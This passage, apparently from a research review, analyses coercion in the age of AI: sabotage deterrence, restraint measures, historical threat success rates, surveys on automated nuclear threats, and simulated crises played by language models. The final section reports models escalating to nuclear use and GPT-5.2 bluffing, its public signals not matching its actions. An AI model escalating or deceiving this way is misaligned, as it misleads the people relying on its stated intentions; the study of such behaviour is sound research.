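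The threat also requires states to know how far their rivals' AI has progressed. MIRI finds the proposal circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to threaten sabotage but would have to threaten sabotage to get them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that counting chips and data centres can mislead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed far less computing infrastructure than rival American models. A state that misjudged a rival's progress could attack needlessly or fail to respond to a breakthrough.

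Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come with any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone threatens sabotage. That may be true, but it doesn't make the threat more effective, since a state that expects to escape detection has little reason to comply. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested them. Vagueness probably suits that threat better than this one, because an attack on a power grid is a distinct event, whereas AI research advances by small steps, and a government told to stop needs to know at which step.

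Carrying out the threat could be dangerous for the state that made it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might risk American dominance rather than attack. Untraceable sabotage would avoid retaliation, and Hendrycks and Khoja say their proposal does not depend on attribution. But a hidden saboteur can't make demands, so it can deny a rival its AI without being able to coerce it.

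*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that mutual threats of sabotage would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it. Defences may eventually make AI projects very hard to sabotage by stealth or cyberattack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that states would then have only the threat of missile attack left, and that this would be dangerously unstable.

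### Showing restraint

The leading state could instead try to make its promises believable. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint, and ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. Hendrycks and Khoja think restraint is hopeless because American promises would not reassure Russia, for example.

But a rival does not have to be certain. Suppose B would keep 0.5 if A gained no lead or left it unused, and 0.1 if A exploited it fully, while fighting now is worth 0.4 to B. Waiting is better for B as long as it puts the chance of full exploitation below 0.25. Measures that lowered B's estimate from 0.35 to 0.2 would be enough to prevent an attack. So would doubts about whether a decisive lead is possible, if they lowered the estimate as much.

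Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. The first, the power shift problem, is that a penalty that seems heavy today may seem trivial to a state that has become far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that governments and their aims change, so even a sincere promise is weak evidence of who will hold power later.

These obstacles make costly signals less useful for showing restraint than for showing resolve. Spending money can show resolve but not restraint, because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from being left alone until its lead arrives, and so would spend at least as much. The same is true of installment costs, which a state must keep paying whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base.

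Tying hands is more promising, since it punishes a state only for breaking its word. In Patell and Guest's basic model, restrained and aggressive states both make the pledge, so the pledge doesn't distinguish between them. The pledge is reassuring only if even an aggressive state would lose more than it gained by breaking it. In the example, A keeps 0.55 under its promise and could take 0.9 by breaking it, so the penalty must be at least 0.35, more than a third of the prize. Public disapproval is unlikely to be that large a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other governments might no longer be able to impose a penalty.

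Patell and Guest see more potential in reducible costs, which a state pays in advance and recovers by keeping its promise. They also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which would make it impossible for a state to exploit its lead. Most of the practical measures they consider have serious weaknesses:

| Measure | How it could reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Gives evidence of current aims | Assurances cost nothing and say little about later behaviour |
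| Training AI systems to respect other states' sovereignty | The systems would refuse to help attack a state's independence | Users can often get round such rules, and retraining can remove them |
| Limits built into AI hardware | Keep threatening abilities out of AI systems | May take years to develop, and ordinary research could still lead to weapons |
| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Suggests that leaders do not want to dominate | Power may change them, and rivals may not notice the record |
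| More oversight of secret weapons programmes | Makes secret preparations harder | May hint that new weapons are on the way |
| Stronger powers for Congress over war and covert action | Raises the political cost of an attack | Legal definitions may not cover a short attack by machines |
| Escrow, with a third party holding valuable assets | The state forfeits them if it breaks its promise | The right amount is hard to set, and a powerful state might seize them back |
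| "Active shields", weapons that work only after an enemy attacks | Cannot start a war | The owner could deceive the sensors or keep other weapons |
| Automatic disabling of the state's own assets if it strikes first | Punishes the attack without a further decision | A false alarm could trigger it, and the state could build replacements without it |

Patell and Guest suggest a form of escrow in which the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic punishment. Under that agreement, United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

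Guarantees about AI systems are especially hard to verify. A rival would have to know that the systems it could inspect were safe, that there were no secret ones, and that a safe system would not help design an unsafe successor. Patell and Guest think several measures together might be enough if rivals are unsure about American power and intentions. They are less hopeful if rivals are convinced that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it.

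Reassurance may also conflict with defence. A state could reassure a rival by leaving its own data centres open to attack, but as Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, it could not then protect them fully. The rival would be reassured only if it could do enough damage to punish bad behaviour. Leaving the sites that exposed would be difficult in the United States, where many private companies own them.

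A state that can make believable promises could also be easier to coerce, because rivals could demand promises from it. Patell and Guest accept that adversaries might use the fear of preventive war to extract commitments well beyond respect for those adversaries' survival. They suggest developing ways for a state to commit to respecting rivals' sovereignty without making it easier for them to extract unrelated concessions.

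## The record of coercion before advanced AI

Judging whether AI makes threats work better requires knowing how often they worked without it. Researchers have compiled data on hundreds of military threats and well over a thousand sanctions. The success rates they report range from 4 to 56 percent, largely because they disagree about what counts as a threat or a success.

### Military threats

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) describes 210 episodes in which a state explicitly demanded that another make some material change and threatened military force if it refused. It excludes threats made during a war and cases in which a state seized territory first and then warned the owner not to resist, but includes probable bluffs, since a target often cannot recognise a bluff at the time.

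Targets complied in full with 87 of the 210 compellent threats in Sechser's dataset, or 41 percent. Two studies he cites found that deterrence succeeded in 50 and 59 percent of cases. The gap supports Schelling's view that compelling a state to act is harder than deterring it, but only weakly, because some states that seem to have been deterred may never have planned to attack.

Threats succeeded 36 percent of the time when the state making them outspent its target on armed forces, and 60 percent of the time when it spent less. Sechser suggests that targets worry more about their reputation when they give in to a powerful state, because it may make further demands. It may also be that weak states make threats only when they have good reason to expect success.

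Threats worked half the time when the state making them also mobilised or displayed its forces, and only 12.5 percent of the time when it did not. This fits the theory of costly signals, but a determined state is more likely both to mobilise and to get its way, so the mobilisation itself may have had no effect. Democracies did no better than other states (40 against 42 percent), although voters should make it harder for their leaders to back down. Because of these two results, Sechser doubts that making it harder to back down (tying hands) works better than taking on costs up front (sinking costs). Nearly all of these mobilisations put soldiers and crews at risk, so the 50 percent rate may not apply to deployments of cheap uncrewed machines.

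### Nuclear threats

Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for a technology that vastly increases the harm a state can threaten. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, analysed Sechser's collection of threats with a stricter definition of success, under which the target had to meet every demand before the threatening state used any force. Nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 percent of the time and other states 32 percent. When nuclear states threatened a target without nuclear weapons, they succeeded only 16 percent of the time. Once the analysis adjusted for other factors, such as conventional strength and the stakes, the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear states was no longer statistically significant, so it found no advantage from having nuclear weapons.

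Nuclear weapons have rarely helped states coerce others, and the main explanation offered is that threats to use them lack credibility. The weapons can destroy a city but cannot occupy a province or free a hostage. Using them would also turn much of the world against the coercer, whose own survival is rarely at stake. Nuclear states made only ten successful threats, in seven crises, and only two of those crises, Suez in 1956 and Cuba in 1962, involved even an implied threat of nuclear attack.

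Brinkmanship means pressing a rival by raising a shared risk that events get out of control. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) argues that the state with more nuclear weapons can run greater risks in such a contest because it has less to lose from a nuclear war. Kroenig's later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, examines 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and finds that the side with nuclear superiority was over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals.

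The two studies measure different things. Kroenig drew his cases from a general database of international crises, and Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 percent of its entries contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers used American aircraft to rescue hostages in the Congo. The database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had not threatened the Soviet Union. Kroenig replied on the blog Duck of Minerva that scholars have long accepted the database and that his result holds in several different samples. But Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed his data and found that the result depended heavily on how he coded the cases and which statistical model he used.

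Sechser and Fuhrmann's work has a weakness too, because most threats by nuclear states have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found only ten demands since 1945 that a state backed with an explicit or tacit nuclear threat. Three, or about 30 percent, succeeded. These were the American threat to Japan in 1945, the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969, and the American threat over Cuba. A different outcome in just one of the ten cases would change the success rate by about ten points.

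Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, argue that supporters of a larger American arsenal confuse deterrence with compellence and expect weapons designed to prevent catastrophe to be useful for extracting concessions as well.

### Economic sanctions

The best-known study of sanctions, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, covers 115 cases from 1914 to 1990 and counts 40 successes, or 34 percent. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 and accepted only five, which reduces the success rate to 4 percent. Of the other 35, he attributed 18 to force or the threat of it, found no evidence in 8 that the target had conceded, judged that 6 were not economic sanctions, and considered 3 unclear.

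Much of the dispute is about whether sanctions have to work alone to count as a success. Hufbauer counts a success if the sanctioning state achieved part of its goal and the sanctions contributed substantially. Pape asks whether sanctions are useful by themselves. Pape's standard is the right one for deciding whether a new instrument could replace force, while Hufbauer's is right for deciding whether it would add anything to the instruments governments already use.

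Hufbauer's estimate of how often sanctions succeed has barely changed. In his essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, he reports that they succeeded in about a third of 224 episodes up to 2014. They succeeded 46 percent of the time between states with cordial relations but only 18 percent between antagonists, and 47 percent of the time against democracies but 27 percent against autocracies. None of the ten attempts since 1970 to stop a military adventure with sanctions succeeded. A government that wants to coerce a hostile autocracy should therefore expect to succeed less than a third of the time.

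Hufbauer's collection contains few cases in which a threat alone was enough. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, searched news archives for threats as well as sanctions and found 1,412 cases, 567 of which never went beyond a threat. Nearly half were trade disputes, which Pape excludes. The target gave in at least partly in 27 percent of all cases, or 56 percent if one counts negotiated settlements and drops the cases with no known outcome.

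The largest collection of sanctions cases is now the Global Sanctions Data Base. *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) extended it to 2023, with 1,547 cases. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) used the new release and found that the number of sanctions in force had risen from about 200 to about 600 in ten years. Of the 455 cases that aimed to defend human rights, about 40 percent had ended in total or partial success, 15 percent had failed and 40 percent were still in force. These outcomes are based on public documents and official announcements by the governments that imposed the sanctions, and those governments have an interest in announcing success.

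### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are difficult to compare with military threats and sanctions because many come with no demand. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness catalogued operations between rival states for their 2018 book *Cyber Strategy* and found that these seldom won concessions. According to Comment Central's review, the book describes most of this activity as limited coercion, or as attempts to gain an information advantage and manage the risk of escalation. A state that breaks into a ministry to read its email is not seeking a concession, so the lack of one is not a failure of coercion. The results show that cyber operations rarely produce concessions as a by-product, but they are weaker evidence of how often an explicit cyber threat would work.

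There are also theoretical reasons to expect cyber threats to compel poorly. Borghard and Lonergan (2017), in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, argue that cyber operations struggle to meet the ordinary requirements of coercion:

- **Communication.** A government that finds foreign code in its power grid may not know whether it is looking at a warning, preparation for war or ordinary spying.
- **Cost.** The damage is hard to predict and often temporary, because engineers can restore the systems.
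- **Credibility.** As with other secret capabilities, proving that the access exists may mean losing it.
- **Assurance.** The target cannot check that the intruder has left every system, or that it will not return.

*Coercion and Cyberspace* (Gomez, 2018) finds that cyberspace gives attackers advantages without removing the obstacles to coercion. AI agents that regained access each time the target closed a security gap would make the attacker's threat more credible, but the target would have less reason to believe a promise to stay out in return for compliance.

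### Threats that leave no record

All these success rates suffer from selection bias because the recorded cases differ systematically from the unrecorded ones. If a weak state gives way because it knows what a strong neighbour could do, there is no threat to record. Recorded threats therefore come disproportionately from disputes in which the target doubted the coercer or cared strongly about the issue.

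Suppose a strong state wants something from a weaker one in 100 disputes. In 60 of them, the weaker state gives way before the strong state makes a threat. The strong state makes explicit threats in the other 40, and 12 succeed. A researcher who counted only explicit threats would report a success rate of 30 percent, although the strong state got its way in 72 disputes.

Now suppose AI makes the strong state more frightening. Ten of the 12 targets that would have yielded to an explicit threat now yield without one, and three that would have refused now give in when threatened. The strong state gets its way 75 times, but the record contains only 30 threats and 5 successes. The measured success rate has dropped to 17 percent even though the state's leverage has grown.

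Coercion can also look more effective than it is because governments don't make threats that they expect to fail. Suppose that before AI the strong state got its way in 72 of 100 disputes in which it made a threat. If there were another 100 in which it wanted something but made no threat because it expected to fail, it would have got its way in only 72 of 200.

The sanctions data contain signs that successful threats kept some disputes from reaching the stage of sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues found that before the 1970s large countries were no more likely to impose sanctions on much smaller countries than on others. They suggest that large countries' threats usually worked, so only disputes between countries of similar size led to sanctions. In the collection by Morgan and colleagues, 45 percent of the successes came before anyone imposed sanctions. If negotiated settlements count as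 successes, the success rate is 37 percent for imposed sanctions and 41 percent for all cases, including those that never went beyond a threat. The difference is modest, but the collection leaves out unspoken threats.

Sechser thinks unspoken threats matter less for compellence than for deterrence, because it is hard to hint at a demand for a specific action. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear states do badly because they make threats only over the hardest issues. They found the reverse, with territory or leadership at stake in 51 percent of nuclear states' demands and 72 percent of other states'. They also found no nuclear advantage when they used a statistical model that estimated both whether a state would make a threat and whether the threat would succeed.

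These tests do not measure how much each state asked for. Another post on Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90 percent of what is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and each succeeds half the time. The strong states gain three times as much. Similarly, if success rates stayed at 30 or 40 percent after states acquired advanced AI, researchers would have to check whether demands had grown before concluding that AI had made no difference.

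### Why threats failed

The recorded failures have several causes, which correspond to the terms in the rule that a target yields when C < (p − q) × H. Governments rarely explain honestly why they refused, so assigning a cause to each case requires judgement.

| Cause of failure | Likely example | Would more capability have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The harm was too small (low H) | Sanctions on Russian oil after 2022, when China and India replaced European buyers | Yes, if it had closed off the alternatives |
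| The target doubted the threat (low p) | American demands that North Korea release the captured ship *Pueblo* in 1968 | Only if it had made acting cheaper or safer |
| The target expected to suffer anyway (high q) | American and British demands that Iraq readmit weapons inspectors in 1998 | Probably not, and it might have increased the fear |
| The demand cost too much (high C) | The American demand that Manuel Noriega give up power in Panama in 1989 | Only if the harm had outweighed the loss of power |

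A lack of capability explains few of the failures of military coercion. The United States had more than enough force to remove Noriega, expel Iraq from Kuwait and overthrow the Taliban, and it did all three after its threats failed. Those governments either underestimated American resolve or preferred fighting to accepting the demand.

Capability matters more for sanctions. Hufbauer reports that when the goal was ambitious, successful sanctions cost the target nearly ten times as much as failed ones. But the low success rate of sanctions between antagonists suggests that higher costs are often not enough. A state has more reason to fear that a rival will use a concession against it than that an ally will, which raises both C and q.

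A new capability may be most effective for coercion when it takes the target by surprise. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), Downes and Glaser argue that states usually account for known weapons before entering a crisis. Those that would be outmatched tend to stay out, so the outcome of a crisis depends on what the two sides learn about each other's resolve. If a threat involves a weapon the target had not considered, the balance of capabilities can decide the outcome directly. Their main example is Japan in 1945, which was already losing a total war and surrendered after the United States destroyed two of its cities with atomic bombs. An unexpected AI capability might give a state a similar advantage in peacetime, but only until its rivals learned to account for it.

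## Survey evidence: how people judge threats backed by AI

No government is known to have threatened a rival with a weapon that software alone would fire, so researchers have no known cases that show whether a target would believe such a threat. Instead, they have described hypothetical crises to citizens, politicians and security experts and asked how they would respond.

### A nuclear threat with and without a human decision

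Schwartz and Horowitz set their crisis in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, and Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, invades Estonia, a member of NATO. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, he announces that AI systems would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is switched on.

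Russia fit the scenario because the Soviet Union had built a partly automated launch system and Russia, unlike the other large nuclear powers, has not pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, which measures how credible the threat is. They also said whether they would support Britain joining its allies in crossing the line, which measures whether the threat works, and estimated the chance that Russia would launch by mistake even if NATO held back.

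The first study surveyed 800 British citizens in September 2023. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of a nuclear launch 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. Twenty percent of the automated-threat group strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. Still, between 42 and 47 percent of each group supported crossing it.

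The wording may have exaggerated the effect, because respondents were told that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, and a real system might well let a leader intervene. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement for a second study of about 1,060 citizens in February 2024. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible. Opposition to crossing the line also moved in the expected direction, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

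In October 2024 the researchers put the milder wording to 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). Because there were so few respondents, they showed each MP both versions, in random order. The table gives the effect of automating the threat in each study.

| Respondents | Perceived chance of launch if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line | Perceived chance of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|
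| 800 citizens | 12.3 points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs | No significant difference (about 39 percent either way) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also reports how people reacted to a vaguer warning in which Putin did not mention nuclear weapons. In the first study, 35 percent of citizens thought a nuclear launch more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56 percent after an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not. Support for crossing the line was about 9 points lower after an explicit threat (45 percent) than after the vague warning (54 percent). Automating the threat changed support by 5 points at most.

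### Why the MPs' answers are odd

The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they did not find it more believable. Automation is supposed to work by making a threat more believable. Under the rule from the first section, a target yields when C < (p − q) × H, and neither H, the harm threatened, nor the MPs' estimate of p had changed.

The MPs' estimates of a mistaken launch make the result more surprising. A launch that comes even if NATO holds back is part of q, the chance of suffering after complying. With Putin in charge, the MPs put the chance of a launch at 38.5 percent if NATO crossed the line and 26.3 percent if it did not, a gap of about 12 points. With the machine in charge, the figures were 39.1 and 28.2 percent, a gap of about 11. By the rule, the automated threat should have been no more effective than Putin's.

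The citizens' answers raise the same problem. Automation increased the perceived danger of defying Putin by about 12 points and of obeying him by about 13, so obeying looked no safer relative to defying than it had before. Fear of an accident helps the coercer only if the target expects the coercer to switch the machine off once the target complies, and respondents were not told that Putin would.

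Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. The first is that the MPs' best guess of the risk was the same for both threats, but they were less sure of it when a machine was in control, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is wise to believe in God because the possible loss from being wrong is infinite. Greater uncertainty would not change the answer of someone who weighs only average outcomes, since a risk equally likely to be 9 or 69 percent is as bad on average as a known risk of 39 percent. The explanation therefore works only if MPs dislike uncertainty for its own sake, as many people do.

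The other explanation is political. An MP who votes to abandon an ally has to defend the decision to voters, and an unprecedented machine may be a better excuse than another threat from Putin. This would lower C, the loss from giving in. If this explanation is right, a coercer would gain more by publicising the machine than by secretly warning the target's government. The study did not test either explanation.

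The effect may also be smaller than it looks. Nine percent of 117 MPs is ten or eleven people. On the full seven-point scale of support, automating the threat moved the average answer by only 0.18 of a point, while replacing the vague warning with an explicit threat moved it by 0.39. Automation has the larger effect only when MPs are counted as for or against crossing the line, where it accounts for about 9 of the total fall of 13 percentage points. Some of that nine-point effect probably comes from MPs near the middle of the scale who moved only slightly.

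The answers also give a rough estimate of how far people believed that Putin had given up control. In the earlier formula, delegating a threat to a machine raises its credibility by a × (1 − b) × (1 − p₀), where p₀ is the credibility without the machine and a × (1 − b) is the chance that the machine is on and the leader cannot step in. For the MPs, p₀ was 0.385 and the rise was 0.006, so a × (1 − b) was about 0.01. If we guess that citizens in the first study put the credibility of the ordinary threat at 0.5, their figure was about 0.25. The story had told everyone that the system was on, so most of the doubt must have been about whether Putin was really unable to stop it. Nothing the MPs had read ruled out that he could.

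Schwartz and Horowitz describe the effects as "meaningful but modest". They had expected the automated threat to make Britons feel more threatened and readier to spend on defence than the non-automated one, but found no significant difference on either point. Both kinds of explicit threat did increase fear of Russia and support for military spending compared with the vague warning. So threatening nuclear use openly may provoke a backlash against the coercer, but automating the threat apparently adds little to it.

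### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union's Dead Hand is the only known precedent for the machine in the story, though it was built for a different purpose. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions, and it could pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker. Some form of it may still be in use.

Dead Hand dealt with doubts about whether the Soviet Union would be able to retaliate if an enemy killed its leadership before it could give an order. People already believed that a country under nuclear attack would want to strike back. The doubt about Putin's threat in the story is whether he would start a nuclear war over a conventional battle in Estonia. Dead Hand is therefore weak evidence that a machine can make an offensive threat believable.

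Dead Hand required an actual explosion to set it off, whereas the system in the story would respond to early-warning data, which can be wrong. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated an incoming American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report it to his superiors. Another Soviet computer program of the period, VRYAN, estimated the risk of an American first strike, but officials fed it mainly data that confirmed their suspicions.

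Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own Dead Hand because new missiles leave leaders less time to respond. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch might appeal to nuclear states that are losing ground, a point similar to Horowitz's about weaker nuclear states.

### Experts and officials

Citizens and most MPs have never managed an international crisis, so it is useful to survey national security practitioners too. *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) addresses a gap in research on whether AI changes military decisions. In survey experiments that Lin-Greenberg summarised for the Cato Institute, American national security practitioners responded to crises between states. Both their own forces' use of AI and a rival's use of it significantly affected their decisions.

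Most theories of coercion assume that leaders respond to what a rival does, but these practitioners also responded to the means the rival used. The earlier finding that experts were less forgiving of accidents caused by AI-directed systems may be one example.

*What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public and concluded that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's advice too readily. If so, surveys of the public may overstate how easily an AI system would mislead military officers.

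*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey of practitioners, which used a questionnaire rather than an experiment. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, invited 350 people through its professional networks and collected answers from 111 of them between April and July 2026. Of those who replied, 87 percent were serving or had served in the American government, and their median experience there was ten years.

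Respondents agreed most about nuclear weapons. When asked which uses of AI should be off limits, 96 percent wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons and 89 percent did not want AI to control nuclear command systems autonomously. Support was lower for the other red lines:

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| AI starting military action that could escalate between states | 70 percent |
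| Autonomous cyber operations | 67 percent |
| Autonomous escalation during operations | 65 percent |
| Lethal force without human authorisation | 56 percent |
| AI in mass surveillance | 52 percent |

If these views reflect American policy, an American threat to let a machine launch nuclear weapons would be hard to believe, whatever the technology could do. They don't show how the same officials would react to such a threat from Russia. The 42 people who answered the optional questions on nuclear weapons were more worried about accidents than about deliberate attacks. In their written answers, some feared that a weaker state would build an AI version of Dead Hand that would malfunction.

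Fifty-one percent of respondents rated the danger that AI-enabled information warfare poses to national leaders' decision-making as high or critical, and 8 percent rated it low. The threat respondents most often put in their top three was AI that creates and adapts influence campaigns faster than governments can counter them (60 percent), followed by fabricated intelligence that sways decisions during a crisis (55 percent). Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a recent example of how easy fabrication has become. In July 2026 Google briefly offered a tool that could generate false satellite images, and within a day pictures appeared that purported to show fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal.

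Fabricated evidence could make coercion easier or harder. A false image of missiles being readied might frighten a government into a concession, but a government that has learned to distrust images may dismiss a genuine deployment intended as a threat. Respondents also worried about declining confidence in intercepted communications and imagery.

Fifty-nine percent of respondents named speed of response among the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 48 percent named legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38 percent named coordination between government and business. One respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Speed was also their main worry about military AI, with 62 percent ranking decisions made too fast for human command among their top three concerns. Slow defense helps a coercer only if the harm occurs before defenders can limit it.

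Of the respondents, 54 percent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 percent expected it to reduce that risk. All were based in the United States, and people who consider AI important were more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the survey, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The questionnaire listed the options in the same order for everyone, which may have favoured those near the top. The survey is good evidence that experienced officials take these dangers seriously, but weaker evidence of how they rank them.

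### Public opinion and the will to resist

A government's resolve depends partly on what its citizens will support. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

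The autonomous defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average score fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. Most people were therefore not opposed to military AI in general. Belief that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support, followed by readiness to use military force. Moral opposition to autonomous killing lowered support for the autonomous system but had almost no effect on support for the six uses combined.

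People who saw AI as more dangerous were also slightly more in favour of their own country's military using it. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest some respondents may think their country cannot do without a powerful technology that its rivals will have. People who consider AI important may also give it high scores for both danger and usefulness, and the survey data fit either explanation.

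If the first reading is right, a state that shows off its military AI may persuade its rival's citizens to arm rather than to give in. Some evidence for this comes from Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, where people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. But the effect was small. The model implies a difference of only about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale between the most and least trusting respondents. Respondents were also not asked whether they would resist a threat, and someone may want better weapons but still prefer a concession to a war.

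### Hypothetical answers and real crises

In an experiment, participants are randomly assigned a version to read, so the groups should differ only in what they were told. The differences between groups are therefore more trustworthy than the answers themselves. Schwartz and Horowitz's first study is good evidence that stressing a machine's control makes a nuclear threat more believable to British citizens, but the MPs' estimate of 39 percent is not a forecast of what Putin would do.

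Governments have faced similar situations with real stakes. American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. The Biden administration set up task forces and ran simulations to plan its response. Survey respondents could not test their first impressions in these ways. They also could not offer Russia a way out, threaten it in return or consult allies, and the main question was only whether to use missiles and aircraft.

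The story also made it certain that the machine exists, which would probably be the main question in a real crisis. The experiment therefore probably overstates the effect of merely claiming to have one. By how much is unknown, because nobody has yet run the experiment with an unconfirmed claim.

The demand in the story is also easier to meet than many that coercers make. Putin wants NATO to refrain from an attack, which is closer to deterrence than to compellence, although Schwartz and Horowitz note that one could also see it as forcing NATO to abandon a commitment. The results may not apply to a demand that a country hand over territory or change its government.

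Ordinary citizens are often a reasonable guide to how politicians react. A review of 162 pairs of experiments, which Schwartz and Horowitz cite, found that the effect ran in the same direction for both groups in over 98 percent of cases. Nuclear weapons seem to be a partial exception, since other studies find that the two groups differ greatly in their support for using them, and the MPs here differed from the public on credibility. Even where the groups differ, public opinion can influence politicians' decisions. In one experiment, members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, because they feared the political consequences of defying public opinion.

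War games come closer to a real decision than surveys do, because players have to act and then deal with the other side's reply. In one series that Schwartz and Horowitz describe, military officers, officials and academics managed a crisis in which some teams could hack into the rival's nuclear command system. Many of those teams did, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 percent of the teams with that ability launched a nuclear attack.

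## Simulated crises played by AI models

War games with human players are slow and expensive, and senior officials rarely have time for them. Large language models can play the leaders instead, hundreds of times, and researchers can read the reasoning a model writes before each move.

Two studies from 2024 set the pattern for later ones. Rivera and colleagues had five models run invented countries. According to a brief by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers. Lamparth and colleagues had national security experts and models respond to the same crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. Much more capable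 models have since replaced those tested in 2024.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In the most detailed simulation since then, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). One country had far more nuclear warheads and the other had a much larger army. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

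On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a separate action. The signal said what the model would do and how it would respond if the rival took certain steps. The action did not have to match the signal. Both sides chose at the same time, and each then saw a record of how well the other's recent signals had matched its actions. This design lets researchers measure bluffing, which is rarely possible with real governments because governments' private intentions stay hidden.

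The models picked actions from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. At nuclear levels, the program also had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one. Only the affected side knew that this was an accident.

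### Threats and concessions

Payne counted 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 (27 percent) of them. Payne concludes that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, but his figures do not establish this, because in some of the other 208 cases the opponent held steady.

The count also lacks a comparison with turns in which nobody made a threat. Opponents might have stepped down in 27 percent of those turns too, in which case the threats achieved nothing, or in only 10 percent, in which case threats nearly tripled the rate. GPT-5.2 has few turns without a threat for comparison, because it made 241 of the threats in roughly 280 turns.

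GPT-5.2 often failed to carry out its threats. In one game it promised "appropriate measures" if its rival, Claude, used nuclear weapons. Claude had already used one, and GPT-5.2 only announced that it was considering using its own. Claude followed through more often, but it made only 34 threats. Its opponents de-escalated after 29 percent of them, two percentage points more than for GPT-5.2, which is a difference of less than one threat. Opponents described Claude's threats as more believable but yielded to them about as rarely.

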